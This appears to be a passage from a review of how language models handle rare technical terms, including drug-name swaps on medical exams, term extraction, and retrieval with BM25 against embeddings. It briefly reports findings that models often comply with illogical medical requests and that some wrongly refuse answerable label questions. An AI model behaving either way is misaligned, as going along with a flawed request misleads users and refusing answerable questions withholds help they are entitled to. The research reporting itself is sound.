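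Among trained models, bits per byte poorly predicts task performance. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 models with different tokenizers that another researcher had trained on the same documents. The strongest correlation between bits per byte and a task score was −0.30, on school mathematics, and the correlation on a grammar test was 0.02. One reason is that a multiple-choice score depends only on which option gets the highest probability, while bits per byte also depends on how probable the model finds the expected form of the answer.

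They also prove that no measure can have all three of these desirable properties: only perfect predictions get the best score, models that make the same predictions get the same score, and all untrained models tie. Bits per byte lacks the third. Any average over ordinary text is also a poor measure of performance on rare terms. Such text consists almost entirely of common words, so a model could get much better or worse at technical vocabulary with little effect on the average.

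Task scores avoid the problem with bits per byte, but a byte-level model can still look better or worse depending on what researchers keep equal between models. BLT and its baseline had the same training compute, the TokSuite models were trained on the same number of tokens, and H-Net and its baseline had the same training text and compute.

### Spelling and knowledge

There is good evidence that byte-level models are better at spelling and more robust to many kinds of altered text. In the sentence-completion test, BLT matched Llama 3.1 on altered text, although Llama 3.1 had trained on about 16 times as much data.

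The evidence that byte-level models know more about rare terms is much weaker. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, BLT scored 57.4% and the subword model with the same training compute scored 58.1%. Algayres and colleagues found that single characters helped their small models with grammar, but larger pieces generally did better on meaning. CharacterBERT's medical tasks contain technical terms, but the overall scores do not show whether the gains came from the rare ones.

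The most favourable result is in translation into English, where BLT averaged 14.0 out of 100 across 27 languages and the subword model averaged 12.1. The gap was widest for some less common languages, such as Bengali (12.7 against 4.7). This suggests that bytes help when the tokenizer suits a language poorly, but it doesn't show that they help with rare English terms, because the test compared whole languages with their own scripts.

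Another experiment with BLT suggests that models get their knowledge mainly from training text. Pagnoni and colleagues built a BLT around the main layers of Llama 3.1 and trained it on a further 220 billion tokens. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, close to the original Llama 3.1's 66.3%, so most of what Llama 3.1 had learned survived the change to bytes. A BLT trained from scratch with the same amount of training scored 25.2%, about what guessing would give.

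## Using language models where technical terms matter

Most people who use language models in medicine or engineering can't retrain the model or change its vocabulary, so they can only decide what to put in the prompt and how far to trust the answer. How much trouble a rare term causes depends on the task. A model answering from memory has to connect the term with what it learned in training. A model extracting terms from a document mainly has to recognise where each one begins and ends. A search system has to find the documents that contain the term.

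### Brand and generic drug names in medical exams

A drug's brand name is usually much rarer in text than its generic name. In Dolma, a public training corpus of about three trillion tokens, the median count was 136,682 for a set of generic names and 698 for brand names. Replacing one name with the other therefore changes how common the name is without changing the drug.

In 2024, Gallifant and colleagues swapped brand and generic drug names in exam questions. They started with RxNorm, the US National Library of Medicine's catalogue of drug names, which linked 2,271 generic names to 6,961 brands. Automatic replacement caused many kinds of errors. Some brand names are ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform". Some brands are creams, which make no sense in a question about an injection. Replacing only half of a combination drug's name produced "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole". After several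 rounds of checking, the researchers had 525 pairs of names, and two physicians removed the questions that no longer made sense. This left 378 questions from MedQA, which uses US licensing exams, and 348 from MedMCQA, which uses Indian entrance exams.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 23 models.

| Model | MedQA, original | MedQA, brand names | MedMCQA, original | MedMCQA, brand names |
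|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 86.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.7 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.1 | 72.8 | 78.2 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9 | 55.0 | 59.2 | 52.9 |
| Phi-3-medium | 58.5 | 53.4 | 72.4 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 70.6 | 73.0 | 68.1 | 73.9 |

Accuracy averaged over the two exams fell for 21 of the 23 models, and the mean change was a drop of about 4 points. GPT-4o answered 21 fewer of the 726 questions correctly. But some of the commercial models' scores look odd. GPT-3.5 scored 97% on the original questions, well above GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro by almost 10 points, so the open-weight results are probably the safer guide.

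A model can match two names to the same drug and still answer a question less well with one of them, so the errors don't seem to come from a failure to recognize the names. When Gallifant and colleagues asked directly which brand belongs to which generic drug, the larger open-weight and commercial models matched more than 97% correctly. Similarly, in *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model to Enhance Annotation*, which describes a search tool for US drug labels, a language model correctly identified 2,037 of 2,141 trade names, sometimes by giving the generic name instead.

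Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions. They searched Dolma for eight-token sequences from the questions and found overlaps for 99% of the MedQA test set and 34% of MedMCQA. They argue that this probably explains why scores fell less on MedQA, presumably because a model can still recognise a memorised question after one name changes. In support, they cite a version of OLMo trained only on Dolma, whose score fell 3 points on MedMCQA and did not fall on MedQA.

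OLMo's result is weak support, because it scored only 31% on MedQA, where guessing gives 25%. It can't have memorised many of the answers, and it had little accuracy to lose. The two exams also differ in format, since MedQA questions are mostly long case descriptions with many clues besides the drug's name, while MedMCQA questions are often a single sentence. The rarity of the brand names could also explain the drop without any memorisation. Nishida and colleagues found that how often a name appears matters even when a model has seen plenty of text about the thing it refers to.

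Two versions of Llama 3 8B with extra medical training provide better evidence of overfitting. They scored 80% and 85% on the original questions, compared with 60% for the ordinary model, but their scores fell by 14 and 15 points when the questions used brand names, about twice the ordinary model's drop.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no published rerun on models from 2025 or 2026. *When helpfulness backfires* used 550 pairs of names from the same collection to test whether models comply with illogical medical requests. It found that they often do, even when they have the knowledge to see the flaw. Because the study measured whether models object to a user's request, it is weak evidence of how well they read the names.

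Newer models are also sensitive to changes in ordinary wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks with changes such as typos, split words and paraphrases. Depending on the category of change, the average loss in accuracy was between 0.4% and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.8% and 9.3% for GPT-5, with wide margins of error. The test did not swap technical terms. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites contrary evidence from RAmBLA, a 2024 medical study in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 kept nearly all of their accuracy when single words were misspelled or replaced by synonyms. These results may differ from those for brand names because a synonym for an ordinary word is usually common itself, whereas most brand names are rare.

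### Extracting terms from documents

Extracting terms doesn't always require knowing what they mean. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (Xi, Deng and Wang, 2025) prompted GPT-4o to list the rare diseases, other diseases, signs and symptoms in texts from the National Organization for Rare Disorders, a US patient group. The collection has 1,041 documents and 5,221 mentions of rare diseases. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o did almost as well as BioClinicalBERT, a medical encoder trained on the task. A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini achieved the best published result on the collection.

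Xi and colleagues also tried adding definitions to the prompt. They took 6,860 definitions from Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, and included the one or two closest to each passage. This helped only marginally, and adding more definitions often made the results worse. Most of the remaining errors were about where a term begins and ends. The scoring requires an exact match, so a model that returns "muscular dystrophy" gets no credit if the annotators marked "Duchenne muscular dystrophy".

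Worked examples help with such an error because they contain information about the annotators' conventions, which a definition of the disease lacks. Even people find these conventions hard. "Rare" depends on a threshold of prevalence, signs differ from symptoms in whether a doctor can observe them, and the human annotators' agreement with one another was only 83.5 out of 100. The definitions may also have helped less because Xi and colleagues chose them by comparing vectors for whole texts, which could easily bring in a definition of the wrong disease.

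The texts in this collection explain diseases to the public, so they contain many clues about which words are disease names. Maintenance records are much less helpful. *Technical Language Supervision for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis in Process Industry* (Löwenmark, Taal and colleagues, 2021) describes how analysts work at two paper mills in northern Sweden. Each analyst monitors about 5,000 alarms a year from sensors on rotating machines, and at most a fifth of the alarms point to a faulty component. The analyst investigates, describes any fault in a short note and orders the repair.

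These notes are valuable because real plants rarely have labelled data on faults, and models trained on laboratory data usually work poorly in real plants. Löwenmark and colleagues therefore used the notes in place of labels. Sentence-BERT, a 2019 encoder, turned each note into a vector, and a second model learned to match vibration signals with the notes. An engineer can then search for signals by describing a fault. But if the encoder represents a term in a note wrongly, the second model learns from a wrong label.

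Analysts write for colleagues who know the plant, so their notes can contain abbreviations that no manual defines. Suppose a note shortens the position of a bearing to two letters. The tokens for those letters are probably well trained, and the tokenizer may split the abbreviation well, but no public text links it to that bearing. The problem here is missing knowledge. A stronger general model might guess better from the rest of the note, but only the plant's own staff or records can confirm the guess.

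Detecting misspelled names is a different problem, because the model has to detect a small change in a string that may be rare in its training data. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* compared GPT-4o with two small specialised encoders. On names from RxNorm, BERTDrug scored 0.855 out of 1, CharBERTDrug, which also uses characters, scored 0.831, and GPT-4o scored 0.721. On a separate set of names outside the models' vocabulary, the odds of a correct answer were lower for brand names than for generic names, about half as high with BERTDrug and about a third as high with CharBERTDrug. Access to characters did not solve the problem, perhaps because detecting misspellings also requires knowing which unusual strings are real names.

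Technical names made of ordinary words cause less trouble. Mancas, Ammam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Domain Model Extraction from Source Code*, used small open models to sort the classes in Java programs into those that represent the program's subject and those that only make it run. In a system for ordering school supplies, they compared the vectors of class names with those of the project's documentation. `SchoolAdmin` had a similarity of 0.60 and `XmlSerializer` only 0.08. `CoolSuppliesFxmlView` only displays the interface, but it scored 0.49 because its name includes the project's name. They therefore used the language model for the final classification, with the documentation and its earlier classifications as context. Context also helps with words like "controller", which can mean a person who directs aircraft or a standard part of a program.

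The method achieved high scores on ten projects, but it depends on programmers choosing readable names. Class names like `CSV2` and `SA_X` would give it much less information.

### Why vector search can miss a rare term

Many systems that answer questions about documents first search for relevant passages. An embedding-based retriever uses an encoder to turn each passage into one vector and the question into another, then returns the passages whose vectors are most similar. Exact word matching works differently. The standard method, BM25, scores each passage by the words it shares with the question and gives more weight to rare ones. The weight of a term $t$ is roughly

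$$\mathrm{IDF}(t) = \log\frac{N}{df(t)},$$

where $N$ is the number of passages and $df(t)$ the number that contain the term. In a collection of a million passages, a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7, and a drug name that occurs in ten has a weight of 11.5. So BM25 benefits from rarity, which is exactly what makes a term difficult for a language model. It has no use for the term's meaning and needs no training examples of it.

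In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) compared BM25 with DPR, a retriever built from two BERT encoders. They used 24 patterns to generate simple questions about people, places and other things in Wikipedia, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" The table shows how often the answer was in the top 20 passages. Natural Questions, on which this version of DPR was trained, consists of questions people typed into a search engine.

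| Questions | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| All 24 patterns, average | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| What is the capital of …? | 77.3% | 90.6% |
| Who is … married to? | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Where was … born? | 25.4% | 75.3% |

DPR did well on the most common names but quickly got worse as they became rarer, while BM25 was much less sensitive to frequency.

A further experiment suggests that the obvious explanations, bad splits and poorly trained embeddings, don't account for DPR's low accuracy on birthplace questions. Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR on up to 8,000 such questions, using names that shared no tokens with those in the test. Accuracy on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, almost level with BM25. BERT must therefore already have represented the test names well enough to distinguish them.

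The change was mostly in how DPR represented passages. Training only the passage encoder gave 72.8%, and training only the question encoder gave 45.4%. Before training, the vectors of passages with birthplaces lay close together. A single vector has to summarise a hundred words, and DPR's vectors apparently captured that a passage was a short biography but lost much of the information about whose biography it was. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes the same weakness in single-vector retrievers generally, and extends it to serial numbers.

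Retraining is a limited remedy because it helps mainly with the type of question in the training set. After DPR was trained on birthplace questions, its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%, and its average over the 24 patterns was still only 56.2%.

Later work also suggests that the encoders keep more detail than the search uses. In *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021), a retriever trained to imitate BM25 found the answer for 69.4% of these questions, close to BM25's own 70.8%, even though it also used one vector per passage. *Latent Terms* (2026) extracted word-like features from embedding retrievers and used BM25 on them to rank documents. This recovered the lost performance on one test where comparing single vectors performed very badly.

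### Search with current encoders

Newer encoders are better than DPR. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 of them could use a description of a software change to find the files that programmers edited to make it. The main tests used 1,265 descriptions and ten Python projects. The table shows the scores for one encoder, jina-code-embeddings-0.5b. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right files are near the top of the first ten results.

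| Descriptions | Embeddings | BM25 | BM25 with added code words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected issue reports | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Programmers' own text, 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
| Programmers' own text, 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Programmers' own text, 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

Embeddings lead BM25 in every row, but by less than earlier comparisons suggested. Those comparisons often used short chunks of the files for both methods. The encoders need short chunks because they drop the end of a long text, but BM25 works better on whole files. For the issue reports, using whole files reduced the embeddings' lead from 0.121 to 0.034, which is not statistically significant.

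The embeddings' remaining lead over BM25 came from descriptions that lack the rare words in the code. Someone may write "the table loses its row labels" when the file contains `reset_index`, and BM25 can't match the two. When Xue and colleagues used a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate likely code names and added them to the search, BM25 matched or beat the embeddings. The same names helped the embeddings much less, and generated prose without code names had no effect. The model's training data may have included these public projects, though, so the names it generates could be worse for a company's private code.

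Exact matching does best when the query contains the rare term, and embeddings help most when it doesn't. Xue and colleagues could not find a way to predict which method would work better on a given query, but a fixed combination of the two beat either one alone, including on 539 queries they had set aside for a single final test.

A common way to combine the two uses only the ranks. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) does this for papers on particle detectors, which are full of acronyms such as LGAD and HV-MAPS. If passage $c$ has rank $r_d(c)$ in the vector search and $r_b(c)$ in BM25, its combined score is

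$$s(c) = \frac{w_d}{60 + r_d(c)} + \frac{w_b}{60 + r_b(c)},$$

where $w_d$ and $w_b$ are weights. Suppose both weights are 1, and the only passage that defines an acronym comes first in BM25 but 50th in the vector search. It scores 1/61 + 1/110, or about 0.025. A passage that comes tenth in both scores 2/70, or about 0.029, and ranks higher. Combining the lists therefore doesn't guarantee that an exact match ends up near the top, and a system that passes only a few passages to the model could still miss it. A larger $w_b$ reduces the risk.

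### Looking facts up in drug labels

A model has to remember much less when the right passage is in the prompt. *BioPulse-QA* (Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving four models (GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) questions along with the relevant text from 162 drug labels, clinical trial reports and guidelines published from January 2024 to February 2025. On drug labels, o1 scored 0.92 out of 1 and Gemini scored 0.90. Clinical trials were harder, with scores as low as 0.362 on questions whose answers the text states directly.

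Of the 2,280 questions, 918 were altered versions with typos, abbreviations such as "BP" for blood pressure, or paraphrasing. Typos affected the scores less than paraphrasing did. This makes sense because the document contains the correctly spelled term, so the model only has to match the misspelling to it. A misspelled drug name is harder to handle when the question comes without a document.

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) tested lookup of drug knowledge more directly in *LABEL*. They compared the conditions each drug treats with its contraindications, the conditions that make it dangerous. In a sample of 574 drugs, Wikipedia's article on the drug mentioned 20.3% of the treated conditions and 9.8% of the contraindications. Official US drug labels mentioned both about equally often.

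The models' knowledge followed the same pattern. Accuracy on questions about what a drug treats rose from 31.5% in the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion parameters) to 49.8% in the largest (14 billion). Accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Because all the questions name the drug in the same way, a bad split or a poor embedding of its name can't easily explain the difference. Missing training text is the likelier cause, but Rayeed and colleagues couldn't confirm this without the Qwen models' training data. The names of the conditions also differ between the two sets of questions, which might contribute.

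Three models with seven to eight billion parameters then received a passage about the drug. For questions on contraindications, the table compares a passage from Wikipedia or research abstracts with one from the official label.

| Does the label name the condition? | Questions | With general text | With the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 135 | 40.0% | 55.8% |
| No | 211 | 17.1% | 12.2% |

The label raised scores by 15.8 points when it contained the answer and lowered them by 4.9 points when it didn't. The label lacked the answer for most of the 346 questions, so the average gain was only about 3 points. Part of the loss came from reasonable behaviour, because the questions had a "not enough information" option and the models tended to choose it when the passage didn't contain the answer.

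The low coverage comes partly from mismatched terms. The reference database often records a specific condition, such as adult-onset myasthenia gravis, while the label mentions only myasthenia gravis. When a passage named only the wider family of diseases, the models often picked a closely related disease instead of abstaining. Coverage also depends on which part of the label the system searches. The "Contraindications" section named only 2.6% of the contraindications, compared with 22.9% for the whole label, because most of the relevant facts are among the warnings.

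The experiment made lookup easier than it would be in practice. The researchers built the general passages around a mention of the condition wherever they could find one, whereas a working system has to find the right passage itself. A model could also answer without understanding either term, by choosing the one option whose name appears in the passage.

*FDARxBench* (2026), which also uses US drug labels, tests stronger models. Answers were much more accurate when models received exactly the right passages, and less so when they received the whole label and had to cite it. The benchmark also includes questions that the label can't answer, and a more capable model is not necessarily better at recognizing them. Claude Opus answered 22.6% of these anyway, compared with 1.8% for Llama 70B, though it wrongly refused fewer of the simple answerable questions (11.1% against 15.0%).

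### Checks on a user's own terms

No one can predict from these studies how a current model will handle a particular company's vocabulary. The people who plan to use the model can test it with fairly little work, starting with a glossary of a few hundred terms.

The easiest check is to count the tokens in each term, including the forms that occur in real documents, since a plural or a capital letter can change the split. The count shows which terms make prompts longer and which to test first. But it doesn't measure understanding, because models handle some badly split terms well. A low count can also mislead, because a term's single token may be a glitch token. Asking the model to repeat each single-token term will expose the worst of these.

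Swapping synonyms tests whether the model connects a rare name with what it has learned under a common one. The user takes questions with known answers, replaces the usual term with a brand name, an abbreviation or an older name, and compares the scores. An expert has to check every pair of names, as the problems with RxNorm showed. The test also needs to be large, because GPT-4o's net loss was about 3 questions in 100, which a test of 100 questions could easily miss by chance. If the model is wrong about a drug under both names, the swap can't show whether it connects them.

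Invented terms test whether the model flags terms that don't exist. Most of the smaller models described earlier accepted fictitious drug names as real, especially names with a real ending, so the list should include invented terms both with and without standard parts. *CLINIC* (2025) used a variation that suits fields with frequent new products. It put the names of drugs approved in 2025 into realistic medical passages and measured whether models with earlier training cutoffs declined to answer. Small open models and medical models did poorly. Either version should also include rare real terms, because otherwise a model that flags every unfamiliar term would get a perfect score. A model that does well may still give wrong information about the real terms it accepts.

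To test a search system, the user can pick rare terms from the glossary, find a document that contains each one, and check whether searching for the term returns that document among the results given to the model. Repeating the test with exact matching, vector search and both together shows what each misses. The test should also include queries that describe the term without using it, because exact matching will fail on many of those. If a document uses a different name from the query, adding known synonyms to the query can help both methods.

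Supplying a definition can fix a failure and also help identify its cause. The user asks the same question in three ways: with the term alone, with the term and its definition, and with a plain description in place of the term. If only the first version fails, the model either lacked knowledge of the concept or didn't connect it with the term. If only the plain description works, the term itself is causing the failure, perhaps because the model is using an older meaning. If all three fail, the model probably lacks some other fact or can't do the reasoning, and a better definition won't help. For abbreviations that only one plant or hospital uses, the system should find definitions by exact lookup in the glossary, since vector search may return the definition of a similar term.
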